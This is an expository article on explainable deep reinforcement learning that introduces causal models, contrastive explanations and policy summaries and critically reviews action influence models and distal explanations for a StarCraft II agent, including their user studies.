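# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents with causal models and policy summaries

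## Agents, causal models and policy summaries

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world, then returns a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for the policy, or for the estimates that determine the policy, and a person cannot understand that network's weights by reading them.

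Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that researchers share no standard scheme for sorting them. Two of the field's approaches are causal models, which represent what causes what, and policy summaries, which show briefly how an agent acts across many situations.

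### A game with four squares

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. It starts on square 2 and can step left or right. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point, square 4 holds a coin worth 10, and the game ends when the agent reaches either. The state is the number of the agent's square. This game is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor here is 0.9.

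The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy. Stepping left from square 2 has a Q-value of 1. Stepping right earns nothing immediately, but if the policy then takes the agent to square 4, the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right. The gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, here 8, indicates how much depends on the choice. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, use this gap to measure how important a state is when they decide which moments of an agent's play to show people.

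The agent does not know these values at the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has it correct its estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose all estimates begin at zero and α is 0.5. When the agent first steps from square 3 to square 4, its estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The next time it steps from square 2 to square 3, it receives no reward, but the estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. With repetition, the two estimates approach 10 and 9.

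This procedure doesn't record where a step leads, so the agent is model-free, meaning that it learns what to do without learning an explicit model of how its environment works. A model-based agent such as MuZero searches through the predicted consequences of its moves before it acts. The corridor needs only a handful of Q-values, which fit in a table. An Atari game has far too many possible screen states for a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network instead. Model-free agents are awkward to explain because they don't provide a readable forecast of what their actions will bring about, and someone has to supply that forecast from outside.

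### Observing, setting and imagining otherwise

The usual formal tool for supplying it is the structural causal model, which *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) connects with questions about interventions and counterfactuals. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang et al., 2023) defines such a model by the variables of interest, background variables that represent outside influences, one equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those whose equations contain it gives the model's causal graph.

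In a toy strategy game, for example, M is 1 if the map is rich in minerals and 0 if it is poor. Half of all maps are rich. W is the number of workers a player trains, and S is the final score.

M = U₁  
W = 2 + 2M  
S = 3W + 10M + U₂

U₁ determines the map, and U₂ is luck, which averages zero. In observed matches, the average score is 12 + 10 = 22 with four workers and 6 with two, so two extra workers appear to be worth 16 points. An experimenter who instead forces four workers on every match replaces the second equation with W = 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. Half the maps are still poor, so the average score is 12 + 5 = 17. Forcing two workers gives 6 + 5 = 11. The true effect of two extra workers is therefore 6 points.

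The other 10 points of the observed gap come from the map. A rich map leads to more workers and, separately, to a higher score. This makes M a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together beyond any effect one has on the other. Recorded matches cannot separate the two effects here, because every match with four workers was played on a rich map. Deng and colleagues write P(S | W = 4) for the distribution of scores when four workers are observed, and P(S | do(W = 4)) for the distribution when the number of workers is set to four. An intervention can also shift a variable instead of fixing it. For example, adding one worker to the number the player would have trained raises the average score by 3.

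A counterfactual concerns one particular match, for example what a player who trained two workers and scored 7 would have scored with four. From the two workers we can infer that the map was poor, and then from the score that luck contributed 7 − 6 = 1. With map and luck held at these values and W set to 4, the score is 12 + 0 + 1 = 13. The figure of 17 was correct for matches in general but would be wrong for this one. A counterfactual also requires knowing what stays the same, or, as the LessWrong introduction *What is a counterfactual* puts it, whether we get "the same" die roll. Researchers can collect such data directly only in a simulator, where they can often reload a saved state with the same random seed and change one thing. This is a considerable advantage of studying game-playing agents.

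All these numbers follow from equations that someone wrote. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, the model will still produce exact answers, but they may be wrong. Deng and colleagues caution that causal inference is only as good as its assumptions. This matters for action influence models, which tie an agent's actions to the arrows of a causal graph, because people have generally specified their structure by hand.

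### Why this and not that

The causes an explanation should mention depend on the question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened generally want to know why P happened instead of some Q, even when they don't mention Q. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller gives the example of a program that classifies a picture as a crow. The beak and feathers are good reasons for the label. If the questioner asks why it is a crow instead of a magpie, those features don't help, because magpies have them too, and the answer should mention the magpie's white colouring.

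Miller draws on this literature to give two reasons why contrast matters. The unspoken alternative shows what the questioner expected, and so what they do not understand. Contrast also shortens the answer, since the explainer can leave out every cause that the two cases share. The philosopher Peter Lipton made this into a rule, the Difference Condition, under which the explainer of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

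It is safer to say that explanations are usually contrastive than that they always are. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher Ruben questions whether causal explanations are inevitably contrastive and holds that traditional theories could account for them if they were. People often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, but they differ. A contrastive explanation sets out the difference between two outcomes, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) explains, while a counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the input that would have led to another outcome.

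### What an explanation can be about

An explanation of an agent can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the agent's behaviour as a whole. In an example from Amir and colleagues, a local explanation of a medical agent would give the reasons for prescribing a drug to one patient, while a global explanation would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

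A policy summary is a global explanation, meaning that it describes the agent's overall behavior. Amir and colleagues define summarization as choosing k pairs of a state and the action taken there, with k small enough for a person to review. Other summaries are graphs, trees or text. A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate the agent's choices. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. One common way to make one is to blur a small region of the screen, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the image.

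Explanations of the same form can have different subjects, which need to be distinguished. An explanation can be about how the environment responds to actions, for example that two steps to the right lead to 10 points, whoever takes them. It can be about how the agent behaves, for example that it goes right from square 2. It can also be about what the network computes, for example that the part of the input showing the large coin raises the output for "right".

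An explanation can be consistent with an agent's recorded behavior and still be wrong about how its network chooses actions. Suppose the agent receives a picture of a corridor with a 10-point coin and a 1-point coin, and the 10-point coin was on the right in every training game. The network may have learned to output "right" whatever the picture contains. If so, "It went right because the 10 points are there" would be correct about the environment and fit every recorded move, but be wrong about the network. More footage of the original corridor would not expose the error, but swapping the coins would, because the agent would still walk right and collect 1 point.

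Something similar happened with Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows, and a popular account is that trained agents learn to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had a saliency map with a bright patch on the tunnel, which seemed to confirm this account. They then moved the brick pattern sideways. If the patch marked a response to tunnels in general, it should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Tunnels are useful in Breakout wherever they are, but the saliency map no longer supports the claim that the agent has learned to aim at them. The test measured saliency rather than paddle movement, so it does not prove that the agent never aims at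 tunnels.

Surrogates raise a form of the same problem. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that a surrogate explains the approximation and not the original policy. They are more critical of systems that learn from human-written reasons to produce fluent justifications for an agent's moves, because the justifications may be plausible without being valid, and the trust they create is then unfounded.

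### Kinds of evidence

Fidelity is the easiest evidence to collect. It measures how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the agent actually does, for example as the share of states in which both choose the same action. High fidelity is evidence of how the agent behaves in the states that the researchers sampled, but it does not guarantee a match in new situations or show which of several rival accounts of the network is correct. For example, the rules "always go right" and "go to the larger coin" both have 100% fidelity in the original corridor.

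In task prediction, people, or sometimes a program, predict what the agent will do, usually its next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider next-action predictions easy to verify but limited, because participants may guess correctly, the explanation cannot include the next action without revealing the answer, and a single step reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds. They suggest also asking participants to identify the agent's overall goal, which requires several agents with different reward functions.

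Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people and DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive and a fourth to lose a life as fast as possible. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct goal |
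|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Even the result in the second row somewhat overstates how well the method works. Participants did well with it mainly on the life-losing agent, which was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify its goal from the minus sign alone. With saliency maps, the most frequent answer was wrong for all four goals.

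A more practical test is to show participants summaries of two agents and ask which would perform better, a decision that a buyer or operator might face. Amir and colleagues evaluated HIGHLIGHTS, an early method for producing video summaries, this way. Success shows that a summary conveys competence, but not that the viewer knows why one agent is better, since a viewer might well choose correctly after seeing the other agent die once.

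Ratings of satisfaction and trust measure what people think of an explanation, which matters for whether they use it, but they are weak evidence of understanding, so it is sensible to measure both. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy, and with the sentence describing the next action, more confident answers were less often right. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance. Users said they were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which are phrased as reasons but give users nothing to act on. Satisfaction and understanding can still improve together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a study with 70 people, those who received explanations were more satisfied and also better at finding the cause of an agent's failure,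 with 86% against 33% correct in one scenario and 27% against 3% in the hardest.

The strongest evidence for claims about what the network computes comes from interventions, in which researchers change the agent's surroundings, input or internal activity and check whether it reacts as the explanation predicts. Such checks used to be rare. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers that relied on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for 3 of them. In their own experiment with Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. When they altered the displayed score, the agent collected less reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency on the score hardly changed, so the maps did not reflect the change in behavior.

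Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is model-free, yet it behaves as if it planned ahead, and it plays better with extra time to compute. Because learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. They far outperformed probes given only the board, which showed that the network contained this information but not that it used it. The researchers showed that it did by altering the internal plan, after which the agent carried out the altered plan. The result holds for one agent on an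 8 × 8 board, and it depended on the researchers guessing correctly which concepts to look for.

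## Why and why-not explanations of a StarCraft II agent

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, each player gathers minerals, builds a base and tries to destroy the opponent's. Workers gather and build, supply depots raise the number of units a player can have, and barracks train soldiers called marines. Someone watching an agent play might ask why it is building another supply depot, or why it isn't building barracks instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to answer both kinds of question for model-free agents, using a causal model of the game called an action influence model.

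The agent plays a simplified one-against-one match and has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack. The nine variables that describe the game are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the number, health and location of the agent's own units; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

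An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each variable. That is awkward for a game, because how the number of supply depots changes depends on what the agent does. Madumal and colleagues therefore attach an action to every arrow of the causal graph and give each variable a separate equation for each action that affects it. For example, the equation F(S, build depot) calculates the number of supply depots, S, from the number of workers, W, and applies only when the agent builds a depot. F(An, train marines) calculates the number of the agent's own units, An, from S and the number of barracks, B, and applies only when the agent trains marines.

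The chains of arrows end at the numbers of destroyed units and destroyed buildings. Variables with no outgoing arrows are by definition reward variables, which represent the agent's goals.

A person draws the graph, and a learning algorithm fills in the equations. While the agent trains, the program saves each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches of these records and adjusts the equations to fit them, updating only those that belong to the recorded action. A record of the agent building a depot, for example, changes F(S, build depot) and nothing else. Any regression method will do. With linear regression, the equation for training marines would have the form

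An (next step) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂B

and learning consists of finding the three coefficients that best fit the steps in which the agent trained marines.

Learning a full model of an unfamiliar environment is hard, which is one reason to use model-free agents. Madumal and colleagues therefore chose to have a person specify which variables influence which, expecting that estimating a few equations would then be feasible.

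### From the graph to an answer

Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings, and now builds a supply depot. To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program finds the arrow that carries this action, takes the variable it points to, and follows the arrows from there until they end. This gives the chain

supply depots → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

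A complete explanation is the whole chain with its current values, here S = 1, An = 22, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings.

In a larger graph, a complete explanation could be too long to be useful. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the variable that the action directly affects, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before them. The directly affected variable gives the immediate reason for the action. The variables just before the reward give the longer-term aim in terms people can understand, since a reward is only a number. If the chain ran from depots to barracks to units to destroyed buildings, the minimally complete explanation would leave out the barracks. The actual chain for the supply depot is too short to leave anything out.

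An explainer can omit what the listener already knows. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to hear that particles from burning waste can reach deep into the lungs, while someone who knows the danger of incinerators only needs to hear where he lives. Madumal and colleagues assume they know nothing about the listener, so everyone who asks the same question about the same moment gets the same answer.

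For "Why not build barracks?", the program needs a second chain, the one for the action that the agent did not take:

barracks → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

It then constructs a counterfactual game state, meant to describe when building barracks would have been the right choice, and compares it with the actual state. The contrastive explanation consists of the values that differ, together with the reward variables of the action taken. This applies Lipton's Difference Condition, since it leaves out whatever the two cases have in common. In the published example, the only difference is that S is 1 in the actual state and 3 in the counterfactual one. A sentence template turns this into the answer that it is "more desirable" to build a supply depot, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

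It is unclear where the 3 comes from. According to the definition, the counterfactual state keeps the current values of the variables that come before the untaken action and recalculates those that come after it. The number of supply depots is not on the path from building barracks to more barracks, more units and more destruction, yet it is the only number that changes. The accompanying discussion refers to an "optimal" value of S, so the 3 seems to be the number of depots at which barracks would become the better choice. The explanation would then mean that the agent has one depot and should move on to barracks once it has three. The definition does not show how to calculate such an optimum.

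The finished sentence also replaces both numbers with "more". An earlier version of the paper, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) released under the same title, has a more informative example. In it, the agent trains marines, and the answer to "Why not build barracks?" begins by stating that the agent has two barracks, which is optimal. When several explanations are possible, the method in that version selects the one whose variables are furthest in total from their optimal values, on the theory that the most surprising fact will best resolve the listener's puzzlement.

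These counterfactuals are simpler than the one in the toy strategy game because they do not hold the luck of a particular match fixed. Madumal and colleagues set every variable to its observed value, which makes the background variables irrelevant, and use the regression equations to calculate the result. A regression equation gives the typical result of an action in that kind of state, so the answer describes similar games more than this particular one.

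### Predicting the agent's next action

Before showing explanations to people, Madumal and colleagues tested whether the learned equations could predict an agent's next action. They reasoned that a model that could not do this would be of no use to a person.

The equations forecast the effects of actions, so the program needs another rule to predict which action the agent will choose. It calculates each equation's forecast for its variable at the next step, then predicts the action whose equation gives the largest difference from the variable's current value. Suppose the equations forecast that building a depot would raise the number of depots from 1 to 2, building barracks would raise the number of barracks from 2 to 3, and training marines would raise the number of units from 22 to 25. The largest change is 3, so the program predicts that the agent will train marines. The rationale is that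 an agent trying to follow the optimal policy will take the action with the biggest impact.

Madumal and colleagues call this an approximation, and it is a rough one. The rule uses the size of a change but ignores its direction, so a forecast loss of three units counts as much as a gain of three. As published, it also compares raw numbers, which favours variables with large values.

They tested it in StarCraft II and in five standard test environments, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly for each of three ways of learning the equations.

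| Environment | State variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 / 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 3 / 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 / 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| Taxi (carrying a passenger on a grid) | 4 / 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
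| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 14 / 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

Learning the equations took less than half a second in every case except the neural network in StarCraft II, which took 3.33 seconds. The neural network brought little or no improvement, so simple linear equations were mostly sufficient.

Madumal and colleagues attribute the StarCraft II result to the game's clear causal structure. In BipedalWalker, the agent chooses how strongly to move each joint instead of picking from a few moves, and they attribute the poor result there to their model's inability to handle such continuous actions accurately. They consider the results reasonable overall. That seems generous for MountainCar, LunarLander and Taxi, where even the best of the three methods was wrong about more than a quarter of the actions.

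The 94.7% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent took each action. Choosing at random among four actions would be right 25% of the time, but if the agent trained marines in nine steps out of ten, always predicting "train marines" would be right 90% of the time. Madumal and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The result also supports the equations and the prediction rule only in combination. It does not test the contrastive explanations, which use the equations differently and do not apply the prediction rule.

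### The study with 120 people

The main evidence that the explanations help people comes from an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and analysed data from 120 of them, 30 in each of four groups. Participants rated their experience with StarCraft II at an average of 2.02 out of 5.

One group received explanations from the action influence model described above, which the researchers call the abstract version. A second group received explanations from a detailed version whose graph also included lower-level actions. A third received an older type of explanation, which states that an action is likely to increase a relevant variable and shows this in a diagram. The fourth group watched the game without any explanation.

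All the clips came from a single 22-minute recording of the agent playing against the game's built-in opponent. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and after each one they could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. The causal groups received a sentence and a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new 10-second clips and chose what the agent would do next. In four of these, the behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier clips with different values, while in the other four it was new but participants could work it out by combining chains they had seen.

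A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so the maximum score over eight predictions was 16. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, while guessing at random among three actions would average about 5.3.

| Group | Mean score | Lead over no explanation | Lead over relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 2.40 (p = 0.006) | 1.97 (p = 0.034) |
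| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 1.67 (p = 0.097) | 1.23 (p = 0.316) |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.43 (p = 0.930) | |
| No explanation | 8.53 | | |

A difference is usually called statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values here are from the paper's table of pairwise comparisons. The paper's running text assigns 0.006 and 0.034 to the wrong pairs, which makes the advantage over the older type of explanation look more certain than it is. The researchers' interval for that advantage runs from 0.10 to 3.83 points, so the advantage could be close to zero or quite large.

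The groups without causal explanations scored only slightly above 8, but they may still have learned something. Madumal and colleagues also scored the answers with no points for "I don't know", and the means barely changed, so participants must have chosen that option only a handful of times in 960 predictions. Those who saw no explanation were right a little more than half the time, well above the one third expected from guessing among three actions. The abstract causal explanations raised this to about two thirds, a real but modest improvement of roughly one more correct prediction out of eight.

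The detailed version did not do significantly better than either comparison group or significantly worse than the abstract version. If the abstract version has an advantage, it may be because its simpler graph is easier to remember, though the experiment cannot establish this.

Participants may have learned about StarCraft II rather than about the agent. The graph contains information about both. For instance, it shows that a player needs barracks to train marines, and people with little experience of the game could use this to predict any sensible player. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between self-reported experience and score (p = 0.45), which is some evidence that knowledge of the game did not decide the result. But they suggest that their scenario may have differed from the standard game, so experience of the standard game may be a poor measure of the relevant knowledge.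 A better test would compare two agents that play the same game in different ways. Explanations that convey something about the agent should help people tell the two apart.

In the abstract causal group, participants who asked more questions did not score higher either (p = 0.33). The explanations may still have had an effect, since confused participants may have asked more questions. But this result does not establish whether the answers helped participants or whether one look at the graph was enough.

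Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The abstract causal explanations received significantly higher ratings than the relevant-variable ones for being complete (by 0.87 points), sufficiently detailed (1.01) and satisfying (0.74). Compared with no explanation, only the difference for sufficient detail was significant. Here too, people's sense of their own understanding did not follow their performance. The causal group made better predictions than both comparison groups, but did not give significantly higher ratings than either for whether the explanation helped them understand.

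Madumal and colleagues also hypothesised that better understanding would lead to more trust, but their results do not support this. Participants rated how predictable, reliable and safe they found the agent and how confident they felt in it, and none of the differences was significant. The abstract nevertheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations performed better. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was a poor player, a good explanation should not have made people trust it more.

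A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), provides a partial replication. It mainly tested an extended method that adds opportunity chains, in which one action makes another possible, but it also compared the original causal explanations with no explanation. Its 90 participants saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the one that resembled the first study, people who had received causal explanations predicted 53% of actions correctly, compared with 38% for people who had received none. This difference was significant in a comparison that treated all the predictions as independent (p = 0.019), but not in a t-test (p = 0.056). Each person made four predictions per scenario, and these are unlikely to be independent, so the first p-value is probably too low. The figures were 71% and 62% in a rescue scenario, and 50% and 46% in one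 where the participant worked together with the agent, but neither difference was significant.

### Good reasons and the agent's reasons

A person supplies the graph, and the equations come from records of what happened after each action. The method does not examine the agent's neural network or use its Q-values or any other output in the explanation. This is why Madumal and colleagues could apply it to agents trained by six different algorithms, but it also limits what we can learn from the explanations.

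Suppose the agent had learned to build a supply depot at fixed intervals, whatever was happening in the game. The answer to "Why build a supply depot?" would still be the same chain from depots to units to destroyed buildings, because the chain depends only on the graph and the action. Depots do allow a larger army in StarCraft II, but that would not be why this agent built one.

Madumal and colleagues say they aim to explain the agent's behaviour through how its actions influence the environment. The paper on distal explanations acknowledges more directly that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so people learn "why an action would be a good idea" but not why the agent chose it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) likewise counts action influence models among the methods that work at the level of the environment or the policy rather than the concepts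 a network has learned.

We can treat a good reason for an action as the agent's own reason only if we assume that the agent pursues the goals in the graph and is competent enough to choose actions that serve them. Calling an action "more desirable" depends on both assumptions. The goals are plausible here because the agent's reward depended on destroying enemy units and buildings. But an agent's reward does not determine what its network learns to respond to, as the corridor with the two coins showed. The agent's competence is even less certain, since the researchers themselves doubted how well it played. People often want an explanation because an action looks like a mistake, and a method that assumes the agent is competent will produce a justification for the mistake too.

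If both assumptions hold, the method can still be useful. A competent agent usually does what its situation calls for, so a person who understands the situation can often predict what the agent will do. This may be what happened in the study, and it would also explain the high prediction accuracy in StarCraft II. The method's explanations may be enough for someone who wants to learn the game from the agent or play alongside it, but someone trying to find out why it lost a match needs more.

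The contrastive explanation can be tested. If the agent is building a depot because it has one depot rather than three, then it should build barracks when it has three in an otherwise identical game. The researchers could have put the agent in that state and recorded what it did, but they report no such test. Without one, the contrast between S = 1 and S = 3 is only a claim about what would be sensible.

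Madumal and colleagues anticipate a different objection, that the learned equations are too crude. They reply that they are not trying to learn the entire environment and that equations can be approximate "but still useful for explanation". In the 2019 version, they also accept that the equations can be wrong. This is a fair defence of the coefficients, because the answer about the supply depot contains no numbers, only the information that more depots lead to more units and more units to more destruction. An equation could overestimate the effect of a depot by half without changing that answer. But the defence does not help explain the agent's reasons, since even a perfect model of StarCraft II would contain no information about how the network chooses.

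Errors in the graph are also more serious than errors in the coefficients, because a missing or misplaced arrow changes the explanation itself. The StarCraft II graph has no variable for minerals, although depots, barracks and marines all require them. Minerals could therefore be a confounder, like the map in the toy game, and regression cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder.

Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of causes by hand is much easier than learning a whole environment, and that the choices can be tested against data. This is reasonable for nine variables. But they name as weaknesses the need for a ready-made causal model and the assumption that the relationships in StarCraft II are linear. The follow-up paper, which also uses hand-drawn graphs, acknowledges that checking them against data may become infeasible in larger domains. Later methods, such as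 the one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), learn the graph from the agent's experience instead.

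## Adding a decision tree to the causal chains

The follow-up work replaces the equations of the action influence model with a decision tree trained on the agent's recorded choices. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) first justified the change on the grounds that the equations predicted actions poorly. Their revised version, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more important reason, which is that the equations describe the game rather than the agent's policy. The new method keeps the hand-drawn causal graph and adds a prediction of what the agent will do later.

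### Actions that make other actions possible

Building barracks doesn't destroy enemy units, but an agent needs them to train marines. A person explaining why the agent built barracks would probably mention the marines. The psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. Madumal and colleagues define the distal action as the one that depends most on the agent's current action. Hilton and McClure's chains explain past events, but the distal action hasn't happened yet.

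To find out whether people explain agents in this way, the researchers showed 30 participants StarCraft II agents with causal explanations, an older type of explanation or none. Each participant then explained eight new pieces of behaviour. The researchers sorted the content of these 240 explanations into nine themes. Actions and features of the game were the most common, and future actions came third. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". These results reasonably support including later actions in an explanation, although people can mention a future action without meaning that the current one enables it.

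### Answering "why" with the tree

While the agent trains, the program saves the state and the action at every step. It then trains a decision tree to predict the action from the state. A large tree would produce long explanations, so the researchers allow it only as many endpoints, called leaves, as the agent has actions. The StarCraft II tree has four leaves:

| Agent's own units | Barracks | Predicted action |
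|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 2 or fewer | Build barracks |
| 5 or fewer | More than 2 | Build supply depot |
| 6 to 18 | Any number | Train marines |
| More than 18 | Any number | Attack |

Suppose the agent has 4 units and 3 barracks, and someone asks why it is building a supply depot. The program first collects the variables on the tree's path to that action, which are own units and barracks. It then takes the action's chain from the causal graph:

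supply depots → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

The program keeps "own units", the only variable on the tree's path that also appears in the chain, and drops "barracks". It then adds the goals at the end of the chain. The answer is that the agent is building a supply depot because it has 4 units and the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues use the graph in this way to remove variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. However, this filter can also remove the reason for the action. According to the tree, the agent builds a depot instead of more barracks because of the number of barracks, but building a depot does not change that number. Having only 4 units is consistent with either action. In general, an action need not affect the things that are reasons for it. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, even though taking one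 has no effect on the rain.

### Answering "why not"

The missing variable is included in the explanation again if the person asks why the agent isn't building barracks. The program starts with the test closest to the leaf, which is whether there are more than 2 barracks, and changes the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99, just across the boundary. It leaves the rest of the state unchanged and runs the altered state through the tree, which now predicts that the agent will build barracks.

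The program then compares the tree's variables with the causal chain for building barracks. Barracks and own units both appear in this chain, but only the number of barracks differs between the two states. The program therefore contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99 and adds the goals. This means the agent has enough barracks and would build more if it had two or fewer.

This is clearer than the earlier model's contrast between one supply depot and three, because the number now has a known source, the point at which the tree's prediction changes. But the published procedure changes only one variable at a time, and only variables on the path to the actual action, so it can fail to find an answer. For example, if the agent has 10 units and 3 barracks, the tree predicts that it will train marines. Lowering the number of units to 5 changes the prediction to building a supply depot. To reach "build barracks",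 the procedure would also have to lower the number of barracks, which is not on the path for training marines.

### Adding the later action

A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action from the agent's previous states and actions. It learns from the recorded games, where the correct answer is the next action that belongs to the relevant causal chain. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it appears in the current action's causal chain.

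In the published example, an agent with 10 units trains marines, and someone asks why it isn't building barracks. Under the earlier method, the answer would be that training marines is more desirable because it gives the agent more units, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The distal explanation is that the agent has fewer units than "the optimal number 18", so training marines is more desirable because it enables an attack, again with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

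The new answer includes a number and a rough plan, but it doesn't quite answer the question about barracks. In the tree, 18 units is the boundary between training marines and attacking. The boundary relevant to barracks is 5, which the method calculates but the finished sentence doesn't include, so the person asking learns why the agent isn't attacking yet. The word "optimal" is also misleading, because 18 units is when this agent tends to attack, and nobody has shown that this is the best time.

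The recurrent network also can't show that one action enables another, because it learns only which action tends to follow, and an action can regularly follow another without depending on it. Under the rules of the game, barracks do enable the agent to train marines. But an agent with 10 marines can presumably attack already, so training another enables an attack only in the loose sense that this agent usually waits for a larger army. Madumal and colleagues describe the network's prediction as an approximation and do not report how accurate it is.

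### How much the tree improves accuracy

The researchers tested the tree in the same six environments as the earlier model and again measured how often it correctly predicted the agent's next action. The second column gives the best result in each environment from the three types of equation that Madumal and colleagues had tried.

| Environment | Best equations | Small tree | Tree without a size limit |
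|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The small tree does better in every environment, with gains ranging from 19 percentage points in MountainCar to less than 1 in LunarLander. All the improvement comes from the tree, since neither the causal graph nor the recurrent network is involved in predicting the next action. We would expect this improvement because the tree learns directly from the agent's choices, while the equations learn the effects of actions and need a rough rule to turn those effects into a prediction.

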